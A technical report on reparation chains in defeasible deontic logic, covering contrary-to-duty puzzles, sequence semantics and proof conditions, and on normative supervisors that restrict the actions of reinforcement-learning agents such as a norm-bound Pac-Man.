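# Reparation Chains in Defeasible Deontic Logic as Supervisors for Reinforcement Learning Agents

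## What a reparation chain is and what a supervisor does with it

A reparation chain is a norm with fallback duties: do A; failing that, do B; failing that, do C. Logicians write it A ⊗ B ⊗ C. Each later duty comes into force only when the one before it is in force and the agent has violated it, and fulfilling the later duty counts as repairing that violation. A normative supervisor is a software module that checks the actions open to an artificial agent against a set of norms. It removes the actions that break a norm, and when every action breaks one, it ranks them. The agents in this report use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error. Chains come from the logic of law and supervisors from research on machine ethics, but both address what an agent should do when it has already broken a rule or cannot avoid breaking one.

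*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes a self-driving car that has followed a one-way road to a private road it has no right to enter. Going forward breaks one regulation and reversing breaks another. A rulebook that contains only these two prohibitions forbids both moves and does not rank one above the other.

In another example from the same paper, the designer did supply a fallback. A merchant in a small computer game crosses a map to reach a market, gathering wood and ore on the way, and bandits attack in certain areas. One norm forbids entering those areas. Another obliges a merchant under attack there to negotiate, and unloading goods counts as negotiating. The merchant cannot avoid the first dangerous area, so it has to enter and should then unload. A second dangerous area lies further on. Crossing it would earn a higher reward, but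 the merchant can and should go around it, because breaking the prohibition once does not cancel it.

### Duties and what follows when they fail

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. It usually starts with an operator O, where O(p) means that p is obligatory. A prohibition of p is written O(¬p), where ¬ means "not". In the weak sense, p is permitted if it is not prohibited, written ¬O(¬p). Many systems add strong permissions, which are explicit rules that make exceptions to prohibitions. Most norms also apply only under certain conditions. For example, a driver has to stop if the light is red.

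*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) defines a violation as a case where O(p) holds and p does not. Nobody can violate a permission, since a person who may enter a room breaks no norm by staying outside. *Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) treats the possibility of violating an obligation as part of what makes it a norm. An obligation "to kill or not to kill" would give nobody a reason to act, because everyone satisfies it whatever they do. Real legal systems plan for violations, so a legislator who forbids killing also lays down what ought to follow when someone kills.

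A bare list of forbidden actions lacks this second part. It divides actions into forbidden and permitted, which is enough as long as at least one available action is permitted. In a normative deadlock, where every available action violates at least one norm, the list rules out every action and gives the agent no guidance. It also doesn't specify what an agent must do after a violation. Contrary-to-duty obligations fill this gap because they apply when an agent has violated another obligation, called the primary obligation.

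The standard example comes from James Forrester, who published it in 1984:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith does murder Jones, Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
3. Smith murders Jones.

We want to conclude that Smith ought to murder Jones gently, although Smith ought not to be murdering Jones at all. Ordinary speakers have little trouble with this, but standard deontic logic, the textbook system, derives a contradiction from the three sentences, even though they seem compatible. Sentences 2 and 3 together yield an obligation to murder gently. Murdering gently is a way of murdering, so "if Smith murders gently, Smith murders" is a logical truth, and the system makes every logical truth obligatory. It also derives O(q) from O(p → q) and O(p), so Smith ought to murder Jones. But sentence 1 makes it obligatory not to, and a further axiom rules out having both O(p) and O(¬p).

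Logicians still test new systems on the example. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) includes it, and handles contrary-to-duty cases by requiring derived obligations to be consistent with the facts. Governatori and Rotolo, by contrast, find it odd to say that an obligation lapses because somebody has broken it, so in their logic the primary obligation stays in force alongside its fallback.

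Forrester's example is not a straightforward illustration of reparation chains, because murdering gently does not make up for the murder. It only avoids adding a second wrong to the first. By contrast, a customer who misses an invoice's thirty-day deadline and must then pay interest makes up for the delay by paying it. Neufeld calls fallback duties "compensatory" when they make good the violation and "sub-ideal" when they merely make it less bad. An agent with a compensatory fallback may in principle break the primary obligation as often as it likes, as long as it always fulfils the fallback duty, whereas an agent with a sub-ideal fallback should break the primary obligation only when it has no choice.

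The ⊗ operator expresses compensation, since A ⊗ B is meant to say that B is the reparation of A. Governatori and Rotolo still rank the elements of a chain from most to least ideal, starting with the primary duty, so paying late with interest is acceptable but second best. The merchant's duty to negotiate looks more like Forrester's case than like the invoice, because handing over the goods does not make it acceptable to have entered bandit country.

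### How a reinforcement-learning agent chooses

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent is in some *state*, which is a description of its situation, and takes one of the *actions* available to it. The environment then moves to a new state, often with an element of chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that may be negative. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time, where a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

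Much of the work on supervisors uses the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze, earning 10 points for each food pellet he eats and losing one point for each move. Ghosts wander the maze and are normally deadly, but they become "scared" after he eats a special pellet. Eating a scared ghost earns 200 points.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then plays as well as it can. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with two moves left, and γ = 0.9. A single food pellet is one cell to the west, and a stationary scared ghost is two cells to the east.

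- **East:** the first move costs a point and the second nets 199, so the Q-value is −1 + 0.9 × 199 = 178.1.
- **West:** the first move nets 9 and the second costs a point, which gives 9 − 0.9 = 8.1.
- **Stop:** waiting and then going west comes to −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1.

The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so it goes east and eats the ghost.

An agent does not start out with these numbers. In Q-learning, the method behind the Pac-Man agents, it begins with arbitrary guesses and corrects them as it plays. Each time it takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward R and arrives in state *s′*, it applies the update

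Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the reward just received plus the agent's best estimate of what comes next. The learning rate α sets how much of that error to correct. During training the agent also sometimes tries random actions, because otherwise it might never discover that an action it rarely takes works well. In a large maze, a table with an entry for every state would be unmanageable, so the agent instead computes Q-values as a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest pellet, and learns the weights.

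This procedure contains no norms. A designer who wants Pac-Man to leave ghosts alone could add a penalty for eating them to the rewards. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues object that penalties do not guarantee the desired behaviour, that one cannot tell from the resulting policy why an action complies, and that even a small change in the norms requires retraining the agent from scratch. They instead leave the learned policy unchanged and control which actions it can choose from.

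### The supervisor's place in the control loop

The supervisor sits between the part of the agent that identifies the current state and the part that chooses an action. At every step, the agent sends the supervisor this state and the possible actions. The supervisor translates these and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, a rule-based logic of obligation and permission in which an exception or a stronger rule can overturn a conclusion. A theorem prover, a program that derives what follows from a set of rules, then determines which actions the norms forbid. The supervisor returns the remaining actions without changing any Q-values, and the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value.

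In the corridor example, suppose the norm base (the rules and priorities that the supervisor enforces) contains only a prohibition on eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues call this "vegan" Pac-Man. Because Pac-Man cannot predict where a ghost will move next, they cautiously count a step into a cell beside a scared ghost as eating it. Going east is such a step, so the supervisor removes it and returns West and Stop. The policy then goes west, for a value of 8.1 instead of 178.1.

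When Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side, moving either way may mean eating a ghost, and so may standing still, since a ghost can step into Pac-Man's cell. Because no compliant action exists, the supervisor returns the "lesser evil", the action or actions that score best on a count of norms kept and broken, and records the violation for later inspection. If only one prohibition is in force, eating either ghost is equally forbidden, so Pac-Man's policy determines which one it eats. A fallback duty would give the supervisor a second norm for distinguishing between the bad options.

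Because the supervisor is separate from the policy, the norms are easy to replace without retraining the agent. However, the agent learned its policy without reference to the norms, so it may end up in situations where every option violates one. Neufeld's example is the car on the one-way road, which could have avoided that situation by taking the regulations into account when planning its route. The supervisor also depends on the agent's account of its surroundings. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, note that in complex applications, sound reasoning about norms will require the agent to capture the relevant features of its environment accurately. This is easy in Pac-Man because the program records the position of everything in the game.

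### Two lines of work

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo introduced ⊗ in 2006 to join a primary obligation and its fallbacks into a single norm, fifteen years before the logic was used to supervise reinforcement learning agents. With co-authors, they then developed several logics that each add ⊗ to a classical modal logic of obligation. *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) describes these as a family and shows that a substantial fragment of them translates back into classical modal logic.

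Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci and Agata Ciabattoni of TU Wien built the supervisor in 2021 with Governatori, who had by then moved to the Australian research agency CSIRO. The two lines of work therefore share an author. The 2022 paper extended the Pac-Man tests and added a fallback duty. Neufeld also used the supervisor during training, with its verdicts serving as penalties. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) write that this technique takes a lot of computation and neglects norms about time.

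*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, including Governatori, 2026) has since applied a two-link ⊗ chain to a simulated robot arm pushing a cube across a grid. The chain required the arm to keep the cube out of the centre cell and, failing that, to move it out. The system searches for a plan at each step using a learned model of the world, so the chain constrained a motion planner, not a reinforcement-learning policy. The chain also depended heavily on accurate perception. For the version of the agent that put the law first, the duty to move the cube out came into force 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube had never been in the cell.

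The supervisor papers of 2021, 2022 and 2024 do not use the ⊗ operator. Every rule in them has a single conclusion, and any fallback duty is a separate rule whose conditions describe the situation after the primary duty has failed. Proofs about chains and experiments on supervised agents therefore use different representations of fallback duties, so a result about one does not necessarily hold for the other.

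## Writing a norm as a reparation chain

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a crossing. It can wait, proceed while sounding a signal, proceed slowly without a signal, or rush across, and it has to pick exactly one. It ought to wait; failing that, to signal; failing that, to go slowly. Rushing fulfils none of these duties. The example is an invented illustration, not a system that anyone has tested. As a chain, the norm is

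crossing ⊢ wait ⊗ signal ⊗ slow

The condition under which the norm applies goes to the left of the ⊢ sign, and what the norm requires goes to the right. Governatori and Rotolo set out this notation in a 2002 preliminary study, *A Gentzen System for Reasoning with Contrary-To-Duty Obligations*, and developed it in a 2006 paper. A Gentzen system, named after the logician Gerhard Gentzen, defines a symbol by the rules for introducing and eliminating it.

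### Order and repetition

A chain resembles an "or", since waiting, signalling and going slowly each satisfy it. But in classical logic, "wait, or if not wait then signal" is equivalent to "wait or signal", which expresses no preference. Governatori and Rotolo therefore read ⊗ as a disjunction in which the order matters. If the first two elements were swapped, the robot ought to signal as it crosses, and wait only if it fails to signal. Grouping makes no difference, so A ⊗ (B ⊗ C) is the same norm as (A ⊗ B) ⊗ C.

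If an element occurs twice in a chain, the drafter can delete the later occurrence, as *Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2016) explains. In wait ⊗ signal ⊗ wait ⊗ slow, a robot reaches the third element only if it has failed to wait, so it has already broken the renewed duty to wait and moves straight on to "slow". This assumes that "wait" refers to the same opportunity both times. If the robot could still stop a second later, the drafter would need a separate name for that action.

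### Joining separate norms

A rulebook may well spread the crossing norm over three clauses:

1. crossing ⊢ wait
2. crossing, ¬wait ⊢ signal
3. crossing, ¬wait, ¬signal ⊢ slow

The introduction rule for ⊗ puts them together. In its simplest form, it allows the step

from Γ ⊢ A and Δ, ¬A ⊢ C, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ A ⊗ C

where Γ and Δ are sets of conditions. The rule looks for a norm that applies when someone has not done A, and attaches what that norm requires to the duty to do A. Clauses 1 and 2 fit the pattern, with "wait" as A and "signal" as C, and yield crossing ⊢ wait ⊗ signal. Clause 3 applies when the robot has done neither, so a second application adds "slow" to the end.

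The three clauses are now redundant because the chain *subsumes* them, meaning that it already contains everything they require. Governatori and Rotolo discard redundant norms only after drawing every possible inference. In their four-norm example, deleting a redundant norm too early makes another norm impossible to derive.

When the clauses have different conditions, the joined norm keeps all of them. If clause 2 applied only at night, the joined norm would be crossing, night ⊢ wait ⊗ signal, and clause 1 would have to stay in the rulebook to cover the daytime. One violation can also have several fallbacks. If another clause obliges any robot that did not wait to log the event, the rule produces a second chain, wait ⊗ log, and a robot that fails to wait must both signal and log.

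Alternatives are harder to express, because the 2006 language has no ordinary "or". In Governatori and Rotolo's example, a boy eats a cake meant for guests, and his mother tells him to buy another or apologise. They approximate this with two chains. In one, apologising repairs a failure to buy a cake, and in the other, buying a cake repairs a failure to apologise. If two clauses require opposite fallbacks, such as signalling and not signalling, the elimination rule cancels both and leaves only the duty to wait.

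### Ideal, sub-ideal and non-ideal situations

Governatori and Rotolo sort situations into three classes relative to a chain. A situation is *ideal* if the agent fulfils the primary obligation or the norm does not apply. It is *sub-ideal* if the agent violates the primary obligation but fulfils a later element, and *non-ideal* if the agent fulfils no element. For a set of norms, the situation takes the worst class that it receives under any one of them.

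| The robot's action | Duties it violates | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | none | ideal |
| Signal | wait | sub-ideal |
| Slow | wait, signal | sub-ideal |
| Rush | wait, signal, slow | non-ideal |

Signalling and going slowly fall into the same class, although the chain ranks signalling higher. Governatori and Rotolo noticed this and suggested borrowing a "degree" of violation from an existing logic of ordered disjunction, but left that to future work. A supervisor that ranks actions needs a measure of this kind.

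Joining the clauses changes the verdict on a robot that signals. The situation is sub-ideal under the chain but non-ideal under the three separate clauses, because the robot has broken clause 1, which has no fallback on its own. Governatori and Rotolo consider the non-ideal verdict mistaken, so they join all the norms that can be joined before assessing a situation.

### Violations as exceptions

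The introduction rule rests on the idea that a contrary-to-duty obligation is a kind of exception. An ordinary exception has the form "if A, then B, but if A and E, then not B". For Governatori and Rotolo, E is the violation itself, the agent's failure to do B. The norm then requires C, while the duty to do B stays in force. They cite the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who described legal obligations as norms that stipulate sanctions, and the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who analysed "ought" in terms of doing something or repairing the failure through a sanction. A person subject to such a norm has two acceptable options, one better than the other.

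Fallbacks can also resolve conflicts between norms. If one norm requires A, another requires ¬A, and neither has a fallback, the system derives a contradiction. Adding a norm that requires B when A fails removes the contradiction, because an agent that does ¬A and B fulfils one norm and repairs its violation of the other. The added premise removes a conclusion, which cannot happen in classical logic.

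The paper then applies the system to four standard puzzles. The first is Roderick Chisholm's, which *A logic for default deontic reasoning* adapts to an office. A manager ought to review the budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval; if she doesn't, she ought not to submit it. She doesn't review it. One natural formalisation in standard deontic logic yields both a duty to submit and a duty not to. In the logic of ⊗, the first and third norms combine into review ⊗ ¬submit, while the second applies only to a manager who has reviewed the budget. Withholding the budget is sub-ideal and submitting it is non-ideal, so she ought to withhold it.

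In the Reykjavik scenario, an official must not tell a secret to Reagan or Gorbachev, but if the official tells one, they must also tell the other. Under the two resulting chains, telling both leaders is sub-ideal and telling just one is non-ideal, so an official who has told Reagan ought to tell Gorbachev. The "Möbius strip" has three norms in a loop: if *a*, then *c* ought to hold; if *c*, then not-*b* ought to hold; and if *b*, then *a* ought to hold. Given *b*, the system derives that *a* and *c* ought to hold, as intended.

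Reparation chains handle Forrester's gentle murder paradox less well. The joined norm, ¬kill ⊗ kill gently, gives a murderer the right duty, but it also counts killing gently as a reparation for the murder. The introduction rule has this effect on every contrary-to-duty obligation, because it turns any norm that applies after a violation into a reparation of that violation. The language also can't state that killing gently entails killing, a step that standard deontic logic uses to derive the contradiction. Governatori and Rotolo think this omission is harmless and suggest replacing "kill gently" with "kill". The resulting norm, ¬kill ⊗ kill, avoids the contradiction, but it no longer really prohibits killing because every possible situation satisfies it.

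### Deciding whether a fallback repairs

Later papers are more selective about which fallbacks count as compensation. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) counts a fallback as compensatory only if an actual violation triggers it. Its example is a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian law. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but destroying illegally collected information before looking at it is a defence. An organisation that illegally collects information and then destroys it unread is "weakly compliant", which still counts as legal. If the act instead required destruction after any collection, even an organisation with a court order would have to destroy its data.

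The act also forbids collecting medical information unless the organisation has permission to collect personal information. Destroying the personal data excuses collecting it without permission but does not grant permission, so an organisation that also collected medical information has broken the law with no excuse. In a chain, a repaired violation must therefore count as acceptable but not as permitted.

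Writing a norm as one chain rather than as separate rules can change whether someone counts as having complied with it. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, failing that pay with 5% interest, and failing that pay with 10% interest. The customer misses the first two duties and pays with 10% interest. Under a single chain, the customer has complied with the contract, which the paper takes to be the legally correct result. Under three separate rules, the customer has broken two of them, even though the rules require the same payments at the same points.

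Other fallbacks improve the situation without repairing the violation. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of a rule that forbids dogs and another that requires anyone who has a dog to have a fence. Putting up a fence helps, but the situation is still not ideal because the dog is still there. A drafter who wrote ¬dog ⊗ fence would declare that the fence makes up for having the dog. A separate rule for dog owners imposes the same duty without that implication.

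An agent may rely on a compensatory fallback as often as it likes, so under wait ⊗ signal ⊗ slow a robot can signal instead of waiting at every crossing and remain compliant. A town that wants signalling only to limit the harm from not waiting should write "signal" and "slow" as separate rules.

Sanctions raise the same problem. A sanction belongs in the chain only if discharging it fully resolves the violation. Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids lending without a licence and states the penalties in the section itself. The 2012 paper writes this as a prohibition on credit activity ⊗ 2,000 civil penalty units, with a stronger rule permitting the activity to licence holders. This chain closely follows the statute's layout. On the paper's own reading of ⊗, it also means that an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty has complied to a lower degree.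 Printing a penalty next to a prohibition is weak evidence that legislators meant this. The chain omits the section's criminal penalty, which can include two years in prison and would be even harder to read as making amends.

The drafter must also decide what happens to the original duty after a violation. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (Lam and Hashmi, 2017) translates contracts from a legal markup language by appending the listed penalties to each duty. A late-payment clause becomes "pay in 7 days ⊗ pay with 5% interest ⊗ pay with 6.5% interest", where each later link includes the original debt. If the second link were only "pay the interest", a customer could comply without paying the bill. Another solution is to make the original duty a *perdurant* obligation, which *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) defines as one that stays in force after a missed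 deadline. The violator then owes both the original duty and the penalty.

### Sequence semantics

A semantics defines when a formula is true. The usual semantics for deontic logic uses possible worlds. Something is obligatory if it holds in all acceptable worlds, and permitted if it holds in at least one. This semantics has trouble representing compensation. Suppose a robot has a duty to wait, and signalling compensates for a failure to wait. A world in which the robot signals without waiting is then acceptable, so not waiting is permitted. But that means the robot had no duty to wait, and the signal has nothing to compensate for.

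In their 2016 paper, Governatori and colleagues avoid this by representing norms separately from the obligations they generate. Each world *w* comes with a collection N_w of the things that are obligatory there and a second collection, C_w, of ordered sequences that stand for norms. Write ‖a‖ for the set of worlds in which *a* is true. Then

w ⊨ a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ aₙ if and only if ⟨‖a₁‖, …, ‖aₙ‖⟩ ∈ C_w

A chain holds at a world when its elements, in that order, form one of the sequences listed there. Separately, waiting is obligatory exactly when ‖wait‖ is in N_w, so the acceptability of signalling no longer undermines the duty to wait. Further axioms connect the two collections, for instance by making the first element of every chain obligatory. For a range of such axioms, the paper proves that the logic derives exactly the formulas that are true in all the corresponding models.

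In this semantics, ¬(A ⊗ B) means that no norm in force has B as the fallback for A. The 2006 paper had left the meaning of that formula open. The semantics doesn't explain why signalling repairs a failure to wait, since C_w is little more than a list of the norms that hold. *Sequence Semantics for Modelling Reason-based Preferences* (Calardo, Governatori and Rotolo, 2018) applies the same semantics to preferences in social choice theory, which don't involve reparation.

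The 2016 paper leaves the user to choose between two axioms for when a fallback duty applies. Suppose a second norm obliges the robot not to wait when an ambulance is behind it and, failing that, to pull aside. If the duty to wait takes priority and the robot waits, one axiom obliges it to pull aside because it has not done the first thing the second norm requires. Under the stricter axiom, the fallback does not apply, because the duty not to wait must have been in force and the duty to wait had overridden it. Only the stricter axiom is consistent with the idea that a reparation requires a violation.

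### How much ordinary logic can express

Lang asked whether the extra operator is necessary, and found that for many purposes it isn't. His translation turns the crossing chain into

O(wait) ∧ (¬wait → O(signal)) ∧ (¬wait ∧ ¬signal → O(slow))

which is a formula of classical modal logic with no ⊗ in it. The theorem covers what he calls the chain negative fragment, roughly the formulas in which chains serve as assumptions and never as conclusions. Within it, a formula is provable in the logic of ⊗ exactly when its translation is provable in the underlying modal logic. The fragment includes every question of the form "given this norm and what the robot has done, what ought it to do now?"

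The result holds for a range of axioms for ⊗, but not for systems that count A ⊗ ¬A as always true, such as the 2006 one. It also shows that, in the basic system, deciding whether a formula in the fragment is valid is coNP-complete, as it is in propositional logic.

The theorem doesn't cover questions about the chains themselves, such as whether one chain implies another. Lang shows that in the basic system no formula without ⊗ is equivalent to a chain in every case. His counterexample compares a ⊗ ¬a with a ⊗ ¬a ⊗ b. Both generate the same duties, since nobody can fail to do both *a* and not-*a*, yet the system can't derive the longer chain from the shorter. This looks more like a gap in the axioms than a discovery about norms. Lang also shows that every chain is equivalent to its translation under a different set of axioms. These include a version of the 2006 introduction rule and a principle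 that turns any obligation into a one-element chain. Keeping ⊗ independent means rejecting one of the axioms in this set. The natural candidate is the principle about one-element chains, because Governatori and colleagues hold that norms generate obligations and not the other way round.

The translation lists three duties and the conditions under which each applies, but it leaves out the repair. Under the translation, a robot that signals has violated the first duty and fulfilled the second. The chain adds that fulfilling the second makes up for violating the first, and the verdict on the late-paying customer depended on this. A supervisor that stores fallbacks as separate conditional rules may therefore derive the right duties, but it needs more information to distinguish a repaired violation from an unrepaired one. Lang's theorem does not guarantee that the derived duties will be right,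 because it concerns classical modal logic, which has no exceptions or priorities between rules.

### Linking duties to penalties without ⊗

In *On the interplay between entailments among obligations and their violations*, Robaldo and Liga link duty and penalty differently. Their system uses RDF, a web standard that stores facts as subject–property–object triples. In their example, John owes £100 in rent, and a property called "has-penalty" links this obligation to a second one, to leave the apartment. The database contains the second obligation from the start but marks it as not yet in force. When the system infers that John has violated the first obligation, a rule puts the second into force.

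They describe "has-penalty" as the counterpart of ⊗, simplified to leave out compensation. They acknowledge in a footnote that p ⊗ q means more than "if p is obligatory and unfulfilled, q is obligatory", because ⊗ also records that q compensates for the violation of p. Their system can therefore derive that John must leave, but not whether leaving compensates for his violation. Lang's translation loses much the same information.

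The two approaches also differ on which duties exist. Defeasible deontic logic allows one to infer a duty to buy a vehicle from a duty to buy a bicycle and the rule that bicycles count as vehicles. Robaldo and Liga reject this inference because nobody can say what the penalty for not buying a vehicle would be. They would use such "counts as" rules only to check whether someone has fulfilled a duty. In the bandit game, the rule that unloading counts as negotiating would then show that a merchant who unloads has negotiated, without creating any further duty.

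Robaldo and Liga assume that every obligation carries a penalty, since a law without one would be ineffective. Where the law specifies none, their system inserts a placeholder, "to be decided", for a judge or other authority to fill in later. Penalties also carry penalties of their own. A ⊗ chain, by contrast, can end. A robot that rushes the crossing has violated every obligation in wait ⊗ signal ⊗ slow and incurs no further duty, whereas in their system it would owe a penalty still to be decided.

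## Deriving which duty holds after a violation

A rulebook usually contains many norms, and some make exceptions to others. To determine which duties are in force, a supervisor has to consider the whole rulebook and what the agent has done. Defeasible deontic logic derives these duties through a proof in which each line must follow from earlier ones under fixed conditions, so anyone can trace a duty back to the rules that produced it.

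### Facts, rules and priorities

The procedure starts from a *theory*, which consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation. Facts are statements that nobody disputes, such as that the robot is at a crossing. A rule has conditions and a conclusion, with an arrow between them in place of ⊢. The type of arrow shows how firmly the conclusion follows, which Neufeld illustrates with birds:

- A *strict rule* (→) has no exceptions. Every sparrow is a bird.
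- A *defeasible rule* (⇒) holds unless something defeats it. Birds normally fly.
- A *defeater* (⇝) only blocks a conclusion. The defeater penguin ⇝ ¬fly stops us from concluding that a penguin flies, but it doesn't prove that the penguin can't.

Constitutive rules state what counts as what, for example that a person under 18 is a minor. Regulative rules carry a subscript on the arrow, O for obligation or P for permission. *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity* (Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo, 2022) contains one rule that obliges vehicles to stop at a red light and another that permits emergency vehicles not to stop. These rules conflict, so the drafter adds an entry to the superiority relation, a list of rule pairs with the stronger rule first in each pair.

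Defeaters are a convenient way to write permissions. Suppose a norm forbids U-turns at traffic lights except where a sign permits them. Governatori and colleagues point out in their 2012 paper that if the drafter writes the exception as an obligation and gives it priority over the ban, every driver who sees the sign has to make a U-turn. A defeater lifts the ban without obliging anyone to turn.

### Proving an obligation

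To prove that *q* is obligatory, one needs an argument for it, meaning a rule that concludes *q* and whose conditions all hold. One must also rebut every counterargument, meaning every rule for the opposite of *q*, including permissions and defeaters. A counterargument is rebutted if one of its conditions fails or a stronger applicable rule for *q* defeats it. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, describe this structure in general terms that fit several defeasible deontic logics.

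The rule that defeats an opposing rule can be different from the one that supplied the argument. Suppose one rule requires robots to wait at crossings and another requires them to wait near schools, while two exceptions let late robots and light robots go ahead. The school rule outranks only the exception for late robots, and the crossing rule outranks only the exception for light ones. A light robot running late at a crossing near a school must still wait, because each waiting rule defeats one of the exceptions.

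+∂_O *q* means that the logic derives the duty to do *q*, and −∂_O *q* means that every possible argument for that duty fails. −∂_O *q* is a stronger result than the absence of a proof. For example, if the only rule for the duty has that same duty as its condition, the reasoning is circular and the logic derives neither result. Factual conclusions omit the O, so +∂ *q* means that *q* holds.

Only a rule about duties can defeat a duty, so a fact about the agent's conduct, such as the robot not having waited, cannot. The primary obligation therefore still holds after it is violated, as Governatori and Rotolo wanted.

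If two applicable rules conflict and neither has priority, the logic derives neither duty. In one of the 2012 paper's examples, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. Unless the drafter ranks the rules, an ambulance in an emergency has no duty to enter or to stay out. Governatori and Mullins think the law should treat both options as permitted, because other norms may depend on whether an act was permitted and a judge cannot refuse to decide. For a supervised agent, forgetting to rank two conflicting norms can cancel both without warning.

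Two duties can also be impossible to fulfil together even when their conclusions are not opposites. Governatori and Mullins discuss an English case about a company that planned to use two ships for two contracts. One ship sank, and the company dropped one of the contracts. The court held it in breach and ordered it to pay damages. Governatori and Mullins represent the case with two chains, contract₁ ⊗ damages₁ and contract₂ ⊗ damages₂. Both primary duties stay in force, and the company owes damages for whichever contract it fails to perform.

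They also reject the principle that an obligation automatically extends to everything it implies. A ban on camping at any time implies a ban on camping on Tuesdays, but a second norm may permit camping on Tuesdays. They suggest a defeasible rule instead, under which Y is normally obligatory if X is obligatory and X implies Y. In Forrester's example, a duty to murder gently would then lead to a duty to murder only by default, and a higher-priority prohibition on murder would defeat that inference.

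### The condition for moving along a chain

A rule supports the first duty in its chain as soon as the rule's conditions hold. Later duties have an extra requirement. For a duty at position *j*, the 2012 paper states it as follows:

for all cₖ ∈ C(r), 1 ≤ k < j, +∂_O cₖ ∈ P(1..n) and (cₖ ∉ F or ∼cₖ ∈ F)

C(r) is the chain in rule *r*, and cₖ is its *k*th element. P(1..n) is the proof so far, F is the set of facts, and ∼cₖ is the opposite of cₖ. The rule supports the duty at position *j* only if the proof already contains every earlier duty in the chain and the agent has violated each of them.

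The part in brackets defines violation broadly. When the facts are consistent, its second half is redundant, because facts that include ∼cₖ cannot also include cₖ. A duty therefore counts as violated whenever the facts do not include its fulfilment. For example, if the robot's log contains nothing about signalling, the robot counts as having failed to signal.

The 2022 paper keeps the requirement that every earlier duty be in force but replaces the part in brackets with +∂∼cₖ ∈ P(1..n). The proof must now contain the opposite of what the duty required. Constitutive rules can help prove this, whereas the 2012 version used only the facts. A gap in the log no longer counts as a violation, so a robot with no record of signalling would owe the next duty under the 2012 condition but not under the 2022 one. In the 2024 supervisor paper, Neufeld's definition of violation is closer to the 2012 paper's,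 because an agent violates a duty if the logic can derive the duty but not its fulfilment.

### The crossing in four cases

For the delivery robot, two rules are enough:

r₁: crossing ⇒_O wait ⊗ signal ⊗ slow

r₂: emergency ⇝_O ¬wait

In an emergency, the defeater r₂ cancels the duty to wait. It needs no priority over r₁, because a defeater blocks a duty unless some rule for that duty is stronger. The derivations below use the 2022 condition, and there is no emergency in the first three.

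Suppose first that the robot waits. Since it is at a crossing, r₁ supports waiting. The only counterargument is r₂, whose condition fails, so the logic derives +∂_O wait. The chain moves on to "signal" only if ¬wait holds. Since the robot did wait, waiting is its only duty, and it has fulfilled it.

If the robot signals instead of waiting, the logic derives the duty to wait as before. This time ¬wait is a fact, so the robot has violated that duty, and the logic also derives +∂_O signal, a duty to signal. It does not derive a duty to go slowly, because the robot did signal. The robot therefore has two duties and has fulfilled only the duty to signal.

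If the robot neither waits nor signals, the proof reaches the end of the chain and all three duties are in force. Going slowly then fulfils the last duty, while rushing across violates all three.

In an emergency, r₂ applies and no rule for waiting is stronger, so the logic derives −∂_O wait. A robot that drives on violates nothing, because it had no duty to wait. The fallback duties to signal and to go slowly both require +∂_O wait, so neither arises. The stricter of the two axioms that Governatori and colleagues discussed in 2016 gives the same result.

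Separate rules can give a different result. One clause of the original rulebook requires a robot at a crossing to signal if it hasn't waited. As a defeasible rule, this clause would still apply in an emergency, and the robot would have to compensate for a violation it never committed. The drafter can prevent this by adding the duty itself to the conditions:

O(wait), ¬wait ⇒_O signal

The 2012 paper writes its separate rules for late invoices in this form.

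Exceptions in the middle of a chain also need care, because they can block later duties. Suppose a defeater cancels the duty to signal near a hospital. A robot that fails to wait there has no duty to signal, so it cannot violate that duty and the chain never reaches "slow". The robot can rush past the hospital without breaking any further duty. A town that wants it to go slowly there needs another rule.

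Permissions can also form chains, written with ⊙ instead of ⊗. Because nobody can violate a permission, a permission chain moves on when a contrary duty overrides the current permission. In an example from the 2012 paper, one norm requires a person to call an ambulance or, failing that, to help. A second requires the person to call the fire brigade or, failing that, to put out the fire. A third, which ranks below the first but above the second, permits the person not to help or, if that permission is overridden, not to put out the fire. If the person calls nobody, the duty to help overrides the permission not to help. The chain then moves on to the permission not to put out the fire, which cancels the duty to do so.

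### How long the derivation takes

A supervisor has to repeat this derivation whenever the agent's situation changes, so speed matters. Governatori and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find all the duties and permissions that follow from a theory in time proportional to the theory's size. They define size as the number of rules plus the number of occurrences of literals, which are basic statements or their negations. When the robot goes slowly without waiting or signalling, the theory has five facts, including the absence of an emergency, and two rules containing six literals in total, so its size is 5 + 6 + 2 = 13.

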